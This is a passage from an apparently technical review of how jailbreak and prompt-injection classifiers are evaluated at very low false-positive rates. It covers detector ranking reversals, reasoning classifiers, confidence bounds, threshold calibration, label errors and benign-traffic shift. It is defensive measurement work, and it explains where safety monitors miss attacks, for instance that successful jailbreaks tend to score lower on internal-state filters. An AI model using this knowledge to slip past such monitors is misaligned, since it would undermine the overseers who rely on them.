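PromptGuard has the higher AUROC, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.5%. PromptGuard catches more at 0.1%, and InjecGuard catches more again at 0.05%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard beats PromptGuard at low false-positive rates, which is true at three of their four budgets. The last change of order is the least certain, because 0.05% of a test set of about 24,000 inputs is at most 12 false alarms.

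The two FLAN-T5 models are a cleaner example. The smaller model leads by 15 points at a 1% false-positive rate, but the larger one leads by 6 points at 0.1% and 15 points at 0.05%. Jacob and colleagues report that larger models perform much better, which is true of the smallest and largest models they tested, but an operator with a 1% budget would do better with the smaller of these two FLAN-T5 models.

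### Classifiers that reason before they answer

Some newer safety classifiers write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested whether this helps when few false positives are acceptable. Language models judged prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, with and without written reasoning. This task is broader than detecting jailbreaks. The score was the probability the model gave to the word "Unsafe" rather than "Safe" when it reached its verdict.

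Their most striking result came from a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on safety data. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the model with reasoning classified 80.6% of items correctly, compared with about 77% without reasoning. These figures use the default threshold, at which the reasoning version wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe items. At a stricter threshold set for 1% FPR, the reasoning version caught 13.8% of unsafe items, while the version without reasoning caught 40.0%.

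Chegini and colleagues attribute the drop to polarized scores. After reasoning, most of the model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and many of its mistakes had scores just as extreme. Without reasoning, it gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to have less extreme scores. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning after each token (a word or part of a word) and asked for a verdict. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on.

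The same rise appeared on average across the false positives. Some increase was bound to appear there, because that average includes only safe items whose scores ended above the threshold. The distribution of all the scores is better evidence.

The TPR falls because reasoning lifts some harmless items to the top of the ranking, among the most obvious attacks. With 1,000 safe items and a 1% budget, 11 such mistakes are enough to push the threshold up into the highest scores. Whether an attack is caught then depends on differences such as that between 0.9998 and 0.9999, which may carry little information. More extreme scores alone would not lower the TPR, because the ROC curve stays the same if every score moves closer to 0 or 1 without changing the order.

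This explanation also fits the smaller gap at looser budgets. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B had nearly the same AUROC with reasoning (0.882) as without it (0.879).

| Budget | TPR with reasoning | TPR without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| 3% | 44.9% | 54.4% |
| 5% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 78.1% |

The size of the effect varies. Among the five ordinary language models that Chegini and colleagues tested on safety without fine-tuning, the average loss at 1% FPR ranged from about 2 to 18 points. Reasoning did not always improve accuracy either. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model was right 77.7% of the time with reasoning and 80.0% without.

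On some datasets reasoning helped even at 1% FPR. Qwen2.5-14B caught 28.9% of the harmful responses in the HarmBench safety benchmark with reasoning and 13.2% without. The largest gain came from a different task, detecting answers that their source documents do not support. On a set of questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a TPR of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its FPR there was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so it made few confident mistakes that would count against the 1% budget.

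The result also depends on how the evaluator obtains the score. When Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, reasoning raised the average TPR at 1% FPR on the safety benchmarks from 10.0% to 15.5%. When they kept the same instructions but used the probability of the word "Unsafe" as the score, reasoning lowered the average from 30.6% to 16.8%. On several benchmarks the stated numbers were too coarse to meet the 1% budget, so the TPR was zero. Even so, the two kinds of score ranked items similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8.

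To remedy this, the researchers averaged the scores from the reasoning and no-reasoning modes with equal weight. On the COVID-19 questions, this raised QwQ-32B's TPR to 79.2%, better than either mode alone. The benefit on safety classification was smaller. At 1% FPR, the average beat the no-reasoning mode for three of the five untuned models, by at most 1.3 points, and did worse for the other two, by up to 3.1 points. Averaging mostly undoes the harm from reasoning, but it requires running the classifier in both modes.

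A simpler remedy was to tell the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised QwQ-32B's TPR with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, though the no-reasoning mode remained better overall.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a similar collapse in a reasoning classifier that reads both text and images. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to choose a threshold. At 1% FPR it kept only about a tenth of its recall. This drop was not visible in F1, the usual summary metric. On harmful responses the classifier had an F1 of 76.6%, almost the same as the 77.3% for ResponseGuard, Na's own classifier, which gives a score without reasoning. Na tested only one reasoning classifier for this effect, so the result supports the explanation from Chegini and colleagues but does not show how common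 the problem is.

ResponseGuard also raises many false alarms at a loose threshold. Na had it check each answer after every sentence and stop it if the probability of harm reached 0.5. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of benign ones. Na chose that threshold to stop harmful answers early and recommends a stricter one where false alarms matter more.

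### Detectors that read a model's internal state

Tehabsim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on jailbreaks. They ran five detectors on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacks were published prompts from twelve families, not adapted to the detectors. For each detector on each model, they set one threshold for a 5% budget and another for a 1% budget.

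They set these thresholds on ToxicChat prompts because thresholds set on tidier benign prompts had produced far too many false positives. They then measured the realised FPR on 500 other ToxicChat prompts.

Two of the detectors, MTK and the linear probe, are especially useful to compare because they learn from the same 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At each layer of the chat model, MTK ranks the reference prompts by how close they are to the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the nearest benign ones. That average rises when malicious references are closer. MTK flags prompts whose sequence of averages across layers looks unusual for a benign prompt. The much simpler linear probe applies logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of one of two classes, to the chat model's hidden representation at a single layer.

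The other three detectors use different signals. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of safe and unsafe examples. These gradients measure how the model's parameters would need to change to fit a given answer. HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal. Windowed perplexity measures how improbable each stretch of the prompt is.

Each cell gives the mean TPR over the twelve attack families, first at the 5% budget and then at the 1% budget.

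| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 57.0% / 12.5% | 74.2% / 17.4% | 60.8% / 16.0% | 55.4% / 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 70.5% / 36.3% | 68.3% / 41.6% | 50.6% / 28.6% | 40.3% / 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 69.7% / 22.0% | 64.6% / 20.0% | 35.0% / 17.8% | 41.0% / 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 48.8% / 7.9% | 8.5% / 1.2% | 9.4% / 0.8% | 52.9% / 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 25.2% / 17.1% | 23.3% / 16.0% | 21.3% / 12.3% | 12.1% / 8.5% |

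On Llama-3, MTK leads the linear probe by 6 points at the 5% budget and trails it by 24 points at the 1% budget. At the 1% budget, the probe flagged 2 of the 500 benign test prompts and MTK flagged 3, so the probe's lead did not come from flagging more benign prompts. The order also reverses on Mistral, where MTK goes from 10 points ahead at the 5% budget to 13 behind at the 1% budget.

The ranking doesn't reverse on the other two models. The probe leads at both budgets on Llama-2, and MTK leads at both on Vicuna. So these results don't show that the probe is generally better at strict budgets. MTK's lead on Vicuna at the 1% budget is also partly due to a looser threshold in practice, because MTK flagged 10 of the 500 benign prompts and the probe flagged 6.

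The AUROCs on Llama-3 were 0.962 for MTK and 0.938 for the probe. If attack and benign scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these AUROCs would correspond to TPRs of about 57% and 44% at 1% FPR. The probe's actual TPR, 41.6%, is close to its estimate, but MTK's is 40 points below its own. This is only a rough check, because the published figures are averages over twelve families. Tehabsim and colleagues made the same comparison for individual families and also found several with much lower detection rates than their AUROCs would suggest.

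Windowed perplexity is a more extreme example on Llama-2. Its AUROC is 0.574, barely better than chance, while MTK's is 0.935. Yet at the 1% budget, perplexity catches more attacks than MTK on average, because it catches every prompt in one family with very unnatural text. A mean over twelve families can hide such uneven coverage.

Tehabsim and colleagues label their table "Not a ranking of detectors". They had to adapt GradSafe to three of the models and used an adapted version of HiddenDetect, so low figures for these may reflect the adaptation rather than the original method. For MTK, they used the random seeds specified in its public release. On each model, the specified seed gave the best or second-best mean AUROC when compared with about 50 other runs, so a typical run would probably rank attacks somewhat less well. The table therefore shows that changing the budget can change the order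 of these particular versions, but it would be a poor guide to which detector to buy or build.

### Smaller and less certain reversals

Akinrele and Gowda found that the ranking of two fine-tuned language models reversed between 1% and 5% FPR. At 1%, DeBERTa caught 74.4% of attacks and RoBERTa caught 55.1%. At 5%, RoBERTa caught 95.7% and DeBERTa caught 94.5%. These are averages over three random splits of the data, each with only 40 benign test prompts, so a 1% budget allows no false alarms and a 5% budget allows two. RoBERTa's lead at 5% is also much smaller than the variation between splits, so the two models may perform equally well at that budget.

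In the larger test on unfamiliar data, which had 384 benign prompts, DeBERTa had the highest macro-F1 of all the detectors, 0.753 against 0.748 for RoBERTa. But RoBERTa caught more attacks at every reported budget, including 43.6% against 33.7% at a 1% false-positive rate. Choosing between the two by macro-F1 would therefore have meant picking the weaker detector at all of those budgets.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, compares fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa and DistilBERT. The two models' areas under the precision–recall curve were almost equal, at 0.9985 for DeBERTa and 0.9979 for DistilBERT, but DistilBERT's partial AUROC below 10% FPR was much higher, at 0.937 against 0.850. Shire and Kim describe this as a reversal at low false-positive rates. This result needs more caution, because they also report that DeBERTa caught more attacks at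 1% FPR, 98.4% against 96.3%.

These figures cannot all describe the same ROC curves. A detector that catches 98.4% at 1% FPR catches at least as many at every FPR up to 10%, so its curve must cover at least 88.6% of the area below 10% FPR. The partial AUROC of 0.850 must come from different prompts or training runs, and it is weak evidence of how the budget alone affects the ranking of the two detectors.

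### Reporting more than one budget

Reporting the TPR at several budgets lets readers with different needs use the same results. For the invented pair, the figures at 10%, 1% and 0.1% would show that B is better for an operator with a strict budget and A for one with a loose budget. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at 1% for deployment and at 5% for comparison with earlier work, along with the realised FPR.

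Results at several budgets can also show that the choice of budget doesn't change which classifier looks best. Jacob and colleagues' best detector, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, caught 94.8% of attacks at 1% FPR and 47.5% at 0.05%. At all four budgets, it beat every earlier detector they tested. Anyone choosing among those detectors for traffic like the benchmark's can pick it without first deciding on a budget.

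Comparing classifiers at a few points on their ROC curves can still miss a crossing between those points, as the table for PromptGuard and InjecGuard suggests. Plotting the whole low end of the curves avoids this if the FPR axis is logarithmic. On a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%, rates below 1% take up half the width, compared with one hundredth on a linear axis, and the point where A and B cross moves from near the left edge to about two-thirds of the way across. Chegini and colleagues used such a plot for a detector of unsupported answers. It shows that the detector has a higher TPR without reasoning at FPRs below 1%, although reasoning gives the higher AUROC.

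The plot should stop at the lowest FPR that the benign test set is large enough to measure. Evaluators should choose their budgets before they see the results. Otherwise A's developer could report only the TPR at 10% FPR and B's developer only the TPR at 1%, and each would appear to have built the better classifier.

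## How accurately a very small false-positive rate can be measured

The lowest false-positive rate that a test can measure depends on how many benign prompts it includes. With 1,000 prompts, a 0.1% false-positive rate allows one false alarm, so the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores, and replacing a single prompt can move it. Even 10,000 prompts allow only 10 false alarms at that rate. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that a few more or fewer false alarms would change the measured rate a great deal.

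*HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on filtering encrypted prompts, compares three existing jailbreak detectors on 1,805 benign prompts. JBShield rejected 0.06% of them, GradSafe 0.17% and Llama Guard 1.83%. GradSafe's rate is about three times JBShield's, but it rejected only two more prompts (3 compared with 1).

### How many benign prompts are enough

Suppose a tester fixes a threshold, runs the classifier on n fresh benign prompts and sees no flags. If the true FPR is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the FPR is below p, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

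(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| To show that the FPR is below | Benign prompts needed, with no flags |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of prompts needed is about 3/p. This is a minimum that applies only if the classifier flags none of them, and a good classifier will often flag at least one. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 2,995 prompts. If it flags one, the tester needs about 4,700 prompts in total to show that the FPR is below 0.1%, and if it flags ten, about 17,000.

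When a classifier flags at least one prompt, the usual way to express the uncertainty is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For k flags among n prompts, its upper end is the FPR at which k or fewer flags would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the FPR at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. This interval contains the true FPR in at least 95% of tests. The table gives the interval for an observed FPR of 0.1% in tests of different sizes.

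| Benign prompts | Flags | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.081% to 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

An observed FPR of zero also has an interval. *MEMSAD* (2026), which concerns the detection of poisoned memories in AI agents, gives an interval of 0 to 0.4% when none of 1,000 items is flagged. For the three jailbreak detectors, the intervals are about 0.001% to 0.31% for JBShield, 0.03% to 0.48% for GradSafe and 1.3% to 2.6% for Llama Guard. The test therefore shows that Llama Guard flags more benign prompts than the other two, but not whether JBShield or GradSafe flags more.

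Malware researchers have estimated how many test samples are needed to measure a very small FPR. *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) estimated that measuring FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1% takes about a million benign files, while about 10,000 malicious files are enough to measure the TPR. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) gave a rule of thumb that the size of the test set times the FPR should be at least 100. By that rule, testing a jailbreak classifier takes 10,000 benign prompts at a 1% FPR and 100,000 at 0.1%. The 19,650 benign prompts that Piet and colleagues used are more than enough at 1%, but at 0.1% they would yield only about 20 false positives.

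These calculations assume that the prompts are independent draws from the traffic of interest. If fifty prompts come from one user or template, the classifier will probably flag most of them or none, so the set measures the false-positive rate less precisely than the same number of independent prompts would.

A different kind of guarantee covers every threshold at once. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of scores in a sample can stray from the true distribution at any point. If a tester sets the threshold for a budget q on m independent benign items, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

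FPR ≤ q + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

The bound holds for any distribution of scores, including one with many ties, but it is very loose at strict budgets. With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the added term is 4.3 percentage points, so a threshold set to meet a 0.1% budget is guaranteed only to have an FPR below 4.4%. Reducing the added term to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million items. The bound is loose because it allows the same error across the whole distribution, although sampling errors are much smaller at the extreme end than in the middle.

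### From an uncertain threshold to an uncertain TPR

So far the threshold has been fixed, but in practice a tester sets it on a limited number of calibration prompts, and a different batch would have given a different threshold. A simple argument gives the average effect. Suppose the threshold is the r-th highest of m calibration scores, with no ties. A new benign prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking, and the classifier flags it if it lands in the top r. On average, then,

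realised FPR = r / (m + 1)

With 1,000 benign prompts and a target FPR of 0.1%, the usual procedure allows one false alarm and sets the threshold at the second-highest score. The actual FPR then averages 0.2%, twice the target. To keep the average at 0.1%, the tester has to set the threshold at the highest score.

The realised FPR can vary widely around its average. *FARE* (2026), a paper on checking which image generator produced a picture, gives the exact distribution of the realised FPR as Beta(r, m + 1 − r) for any continuous distribution of scores. For 10,000 calibration items and a 0.1% target, the central 95% range is 0.048% to 0.171%.

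The next table shows how this spread affects the TPR of classifiers A and B, the invented pair with normally distributed scores. At an FPR of exactly 0.1%, A catches 14% of attacks and B catches 37%.

| Calibration prompts | Threshold | 95% range of realised FPR | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest score | 0.0025% to 0.37% | 2% to 25% | 20% to 44% |
| 10,000 | 10th-highest | 0.048% to 0.17% | 10% to 18% | 33% to 40% |
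| 100,000 | 100th-highest | 0.081% to 0.12% | 12% to 15% | 35% to 38% |

With 1,000 prompts, chance errors in setting the two thresholds could make A appear better than B. The TPR is this sensitive to the threshold because the ROC curve is steep near its left edge. A's curve has a slope of about 65 at 0.1% FPR, so raising the FPR by 0.01 percentage points raises the TPR by about 0.65 percentage points.

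Attacks with similar scores make the problem worse. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on Llama-2 with 500 attack prompts that all contained the same request. MTK caught 11.4% of them when its realised FPR was 5.4%, and all of them when it was 7.6%. Those two rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms on their 500 benign test prompts. They also calculated that with 200 calibration prompts, a detector with a 5% FPR budget could have a realised FPR of about 9%.

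An operator who wants to be 95% sure of keeping the false-positive rate (FPR) within 0.1% has to set a stricter threshold than one that flags 0.1% of the calibration prompts. With 10,000 calibration prompts, the threshold must be the fifth-highest score rather than the eleventh-highest. With 2,995, it must be the highest score, for the same reason that 2,995 prompts without a flag are enough to show an FPR below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Testing on more prompts afterwards gives a better estimate of the threshold's FPR but doesn't improve a threshold set on too few.

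Chen and colleagues note that controlling the FPR doesn't control the share of missed attacks. Where benign scores are sparse, a threshold can move a long way with almost no change in FPR, and may cross the scores of many attacks.

Even if the threshold is exactly right, the measured TPR is uncertain because the number of attacks is limited. The toy classifier detected 46 of 100 attacks, which gives a 95% interval of 36% to 56%. In the smallest attack family that Tehabsim and colleagues used, MTK caught 10 of 19 prompts on Vicuna, which gives a 95% interval of 29% to 76%.

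### Setting the threshold on the test prompts

Setting the threshold on the test prompts, as Jacob and colleagues did, automatically makes the reported FPR match the budget, but it also tends to make the reported TPR too high. With one allowed false alarm among 1,000 prompts, the threshold's true FPR averages 0.2%, so classifier A's reported TPR would average about 18%, instead of the 14% it has at a true FPR of 0.1%. When the budget allows k false alarms, the true FPR averages about (k + 1)/k times the budget. It therefore exceeds the budget by an average of only 10% with ten allowed false alarms and 1% with a hundred, although it can still be far above or below the budget in any single test.

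Nguyen and colleagues found that every earlier malware study they knew of either set its thresholds on the test set or did not explain how it set them. In their own experiments, setting thresholds on the test set changed the TPR by more than 30% in relative terms for some models, and the error generally grew as the FPR fell. They instead set thresholds on a separate validation set and reported the realised FPR along with the TPR.

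Setting the threshold on one set of files and measuring the FPR on another can also reveal problems unrelated to sample size. Nguyen and colleagues had a target FPR of 0.1% and aimed for 0.09% to leave a margin. On the test set, the FPR was 0.097% for a group of neural networks but 0.149% for a group of decision-tree models. The test set had 2.8 million benign files, so chance can't explain the overshoot. The models' scores must have differed systematically between the validation files and the test files. Setting the threshold on the test set would have hidden this difference, because the FPR would have come out at exactly 0.1%.

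To compare detectors that overshoot by different amounts, they subtracted a penalty:

score = TPR − max(realised FPR − target, 0) / target

The decision-tree models caught 52.6% of malware but exceeded the target false-positive rate by 49%, so their score was 0.03. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, but the penalty prevents a detector from raising its score by exceeding the target.

*TRUST* (2026), a study of breast-cancer screening, kept 80% of its data for a single final test and calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound from the result. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for both setting the threshold and checking it. If a tester divides 10,000 benign prompts equally, a 0.1% false-positive limit allows five false alarms in the 5,000 prompts used to set the threshold, and the tester can expect about five more in the 5,000 used to check it.

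### Classifiers with few distinct scores

Suppose a classifier gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10. Among benign prompts, 0.4% score 10 and another 1.7% score 9. Flagging only the 10s gives an FPR of 0.4%, flagging the 9s as well gives 2.1%, and no threshold gives a rate in between. If the FPR limit is 1%, the tester has to use the threshold that gives 0.4%. If the limit is 0.1%, the classifier can't flag anything.

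Suppose that flagging only the prompts that score 10 catches 30% of attacks at an FPR of 0.4%, and that another 21% of attacks score 9. Also flagging a random 35% of the prompts that score 9, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma allows, would raise the FPR to 1% and the TPR to about 37%. An operator is unlikely to want this, because the system could refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Software that joins the points of a ROC curve with straight lines also gives a TPR of about 37% at an FPR of 1%, although no single threshold can achieve it. A tester should report the TPR of 30% together with its FPR of 0.4%.

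Some ties come only from rounding. A classifier may give two prompts the probabilities 0.99991 and 0.99996, and a results file with three decimal places will record both as 1.000. Keeping more digits fixes this, but it helps less when the classifier itself gives many prompts the same extreme score, as some models do after reasoning. *FARE* also warns that its formula for the realised FPR doesn't apply to tied scores unless the tester specifies how to break the ties.

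The automated judges that decide whether an attack succeeded have the same problem. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied several such judges to the same model outputs. One judge, which scored responses from 0 to 10, gave mostly 0s and 10s, so the measured success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the cutoff. For another judge, which scored from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 lowered the measured success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

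### Harmful prompts in the benign set

A few labelling mistakes can badly distort the TPR measured at a very low false-positive rate. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 "benign" prompts are really harmful, and that a perfect classifier scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A false-positive budget of 0.1% allows 10 false alarms. The 50 mislabelled prompts have the highest scores in the benign set, so the threshold has to be set where only 10 of them exceed it. If the attacks in the test resemble those 50 prompts, a similar share of them will exceed the threshold, and the measured TPR will be about 20% instead of 100%.

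More generally, if a share ε of the benign set is actually harmful and the allowed FPR α is smaller than ε, a perfect classifier gets a TPR of about α/ε. In this example, the labeling errors don't lower a perfect classifier's TPR at 1% FPR, because the 100 allowed false alarms cover all 50 errors. Weaker classifiers lose less TPR. At 0.1% FPR, the 50 errors would lower classifier A's TPR from 14% to about 10%. This would shrink a perfect classifier's lead over A from 86 points to about 10, so such errors could make a major improvement look minor.

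Labeling errors in the attack set affect the measurement far less. If 0.5% of the "attacks" are really harmless, a perfect classifier's measured TPR falls from 100% to 99.5%.

Piet and colleagues found a real case of this size in their benign prompts, which came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a public chatbot. They had a model answer each prompt, used an automated filter to find toxic answers, and read the 1,200 prompts that had produced them. They found 54 jailbreaks. If these had stayed in the benign set, a perfect classifier would have caught only a little over a third of attacks at 0.1% FPR. Their search would have missed any jailbreak that didn't produce a toxic answer, but few such prompts can have affected the result, because their best detector later reached a TPR of 99.7% at the same FPR.

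Other checks have also found labels that were wrong when a classifier was right:

- *Prompt injection.* The audit in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined eight false positives. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the dataset's labels did not cover.
- *Harmful prompts and responses.* The developers of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) judged that 77% of their classifier's apparent misses were harmless items that the benchmarks had labelled harmful. They were marking their own classifier's work, so the figure may be too high.
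- *Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded.* For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled 84 responses on which an automated evaluator and a human had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They overturned the human label in 18 cases.

Relabelling only the disagreements makes a classifier look better than it is, because the reviewers never see the cases where the classifier and the original label were both wrong. Checking only one classifier's false positives is also unfair to its rivals. A fairer method is to collect the highest-scoring benign prompts from every classifier being compared and have people relabel them blind. This takes little work, since only the top of each ranking affects the threshold. Some prompts will remain disputed, such as technical questions that are harmless from most people but dangerous from a few.

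### How reliable the harm labels are

Researchers often use an automated evaluator to decide whether a model's response is harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels on sets of 400 and 330 responses. The best, JADES, labelled 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set and 3.9% in the second as successes. On the second set, which was harder because it left out refusals, the JailbreakBench evaluator was right about only 64.7% of the responses it labelled as successful jailbreaks. If researchers used its labels to choose the harmful responses for a test, more than a third of those responses would be ones that people considered failures.

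The human labels are also imperfect. Three people labelled each response in the first set, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect. JADES may have had an advantage on that set because its developers created it, but it also came first on the second set, which other researchers built.

Wan and colleagues compared eight evaluators on 1,040 responses to one type of attack. A human annotator judged that the attack had succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 of the responses, most of them cases where the attack had obviously failed, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the annotator had counted as successes. Some disagreements came from errors, such as OpenAI's moderation tool flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. Others came from different definitions of success, since one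 evaluator counted anything that was not a refusal while others looked for content that could do harm. The human reference came from a single annotator, so it is only one reasonable standard.

The definition of success can matter even more than this. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 responses judged by the HarmBench classifier, and only 3 met their stricter standard. With so few responses, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, but even 20% is low. In Mu's comparison, the same classifier agreed with people 88.3% of the time on the first set. The two results are compatible because Mu counted partly successful jailbreaks as successes, whereas Tehabsim and colleagues asked whether the response would help someone cause harm.

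### Detecting attacks and preventing harm

In most of these tests, a "true positive" is a flagged attack prompt, whether or not the attack would have succeeded. The TPR therefore equals the share of harmful answers prevented only if classifiers catch successful and failed attacks equally often. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a case where the two rates differed.

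In one experiment, a Llama model received 100 harmful requests embedded in jailbreak prompts and gave harmful answers to 27. A filter then scored the prompts from the model's internal attention patterns. Its threshold was set for a 5% FPR, and the measured FPR was 5.7%. The filter flagged 31 of the 73 failed attacks and 4 of the 27 successful ones, so its TPR was 35% but it prevented only 15% of the harmful answers. At a target FPR of 10%, the TPR was 67% and the filter prevented 30% of the harmful answers.

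One likely reason is that the filter and the model rely on similar signals. A prompt that hides its purpose well enough to get an answer may also score low on a filter that uses the model's internal state. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 27 successful attacks. At the 5% budget, the 95% interval for the difference between the two detection rates runs from 9 to 45 percentage points. However, Luo and colleagues found that successful attacks also tended to score lower than failed ones on other models and with a second automated judge.

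Counting all attack prompts can also understate how well a detector catches harmful attacks. At 1% FPR, the detector from Piet and colleagues that tries out a suspicious prompt with ten test requests caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts but 95.9% of those that had produced harmful output. It looks much worse than a good prompt classifier when judged by attack prompts alone, although most of the attempts it missed had produced no harmful output.

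## Tests that change the benign traffic

The intervals in the previous section assume that new benign prompts come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. If they don't, the false-positive rate can change by far more than sampling error, and a larger calibration set from the original source doesn't help. A classifier's "1% FPR" therefore applies only to the population of benign prompts it was measured on.

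### One threshold, several false-positive rates

Let P be the benign population that supplies the calibration set, and Q another one, such as the users of a different app. Write F_P(t) and F_Q(t) for the share of each population that scores at or below t. Leaving sampling error aside, the tester chooses the threshold τ so that

1 − F_P(τ) = α

and the realised FPR on Q is

1 − F_Q(τ)

These are equal only if the same share of both populations scores above τ.

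The hypothetical classifiers A and B give benign prompts normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a new population raises one classifier's benign scores by d, its actual FPR becomes 1 − Φ(z − d), where z is the old threshold.

| Rise in benign scores | Realised FPR, threshold set for 1% | Realised FPR, threshold set for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.48% |
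| 1 | 9.2% | 1.8% |

The relative error is larger at the stricter budget. A rise of 1 in the mean benign score multiplies the 1% false-positive rate by nine and the 0.1% rate by eighteen. Even if the mean stays at 0, the threshold set for 1% flags 6% of benign traffic when the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5.

Two classifiers may respond to different features of the same prompts, so a new benign population can shift one classifier's scores but not the other's. Suppose Q raises B's benign scores by 1 and changes nothing else. On P, with both classifiers at 1% FPR, B catches 51% of attacks and A catches 37%. On Q, at the same thresholds, B's FPR rises to 9.2% while A's stays at 1%. To bring B back to 1%, the tester has to raise its threshold to 3.33, where it catches only 32% of attacks. A still catches 37%, so it is now the better classifier at 1% FPR, although only the benign traffic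 has changed.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect on the five detectors and four chat models described earlier. They used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set thresholds for a 5% FPR. MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but on real users' prompts from ToxicChat it was 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

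The linear probe, GradSafe and windowed perplexity also had false-positive rates above 5% on ToxicChat with all four models, and HiddenDetect did with three. On WildChat, the other set of real conversations, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded 5%. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few obvious attacks among the benign prompts can't explain the result.

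Sampling error can't explain it either. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone might produce an FPR of about 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher. The researchers also calibrated MTK on subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set. The resulting FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, which suggests that the source of the prompts is the cause.

MTK and the linear probe use other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, which may be why they give Dolly prompts unusually low scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't learn from Dolly and still exceeded the target false-positive rate.

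Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought the FPR back to about 5%, at a cost in detection. These are the results for Llama-2, with the TPR averaged over the twelve attack families:

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
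| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Both TPR columns could be labeled "TPR at 5% FPR", even though their thresholds differ. With the Dolly thresholds, MTK ranks first and beats GradSafe by 19 points, but it also flags three times as many real users' prompts. With the ToxicChat thresholds, MTK ranks third, about 13 points behind GradSafe.

A threshold from the wrong population can also be too strict. On Mistral, HiddenDetect's threshold from Dolly flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts and caught 3.7% of attacks. The threshold from ToxicChat raised the detector's TPR to 9.4%, which is still poor. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but the match was still not exact.

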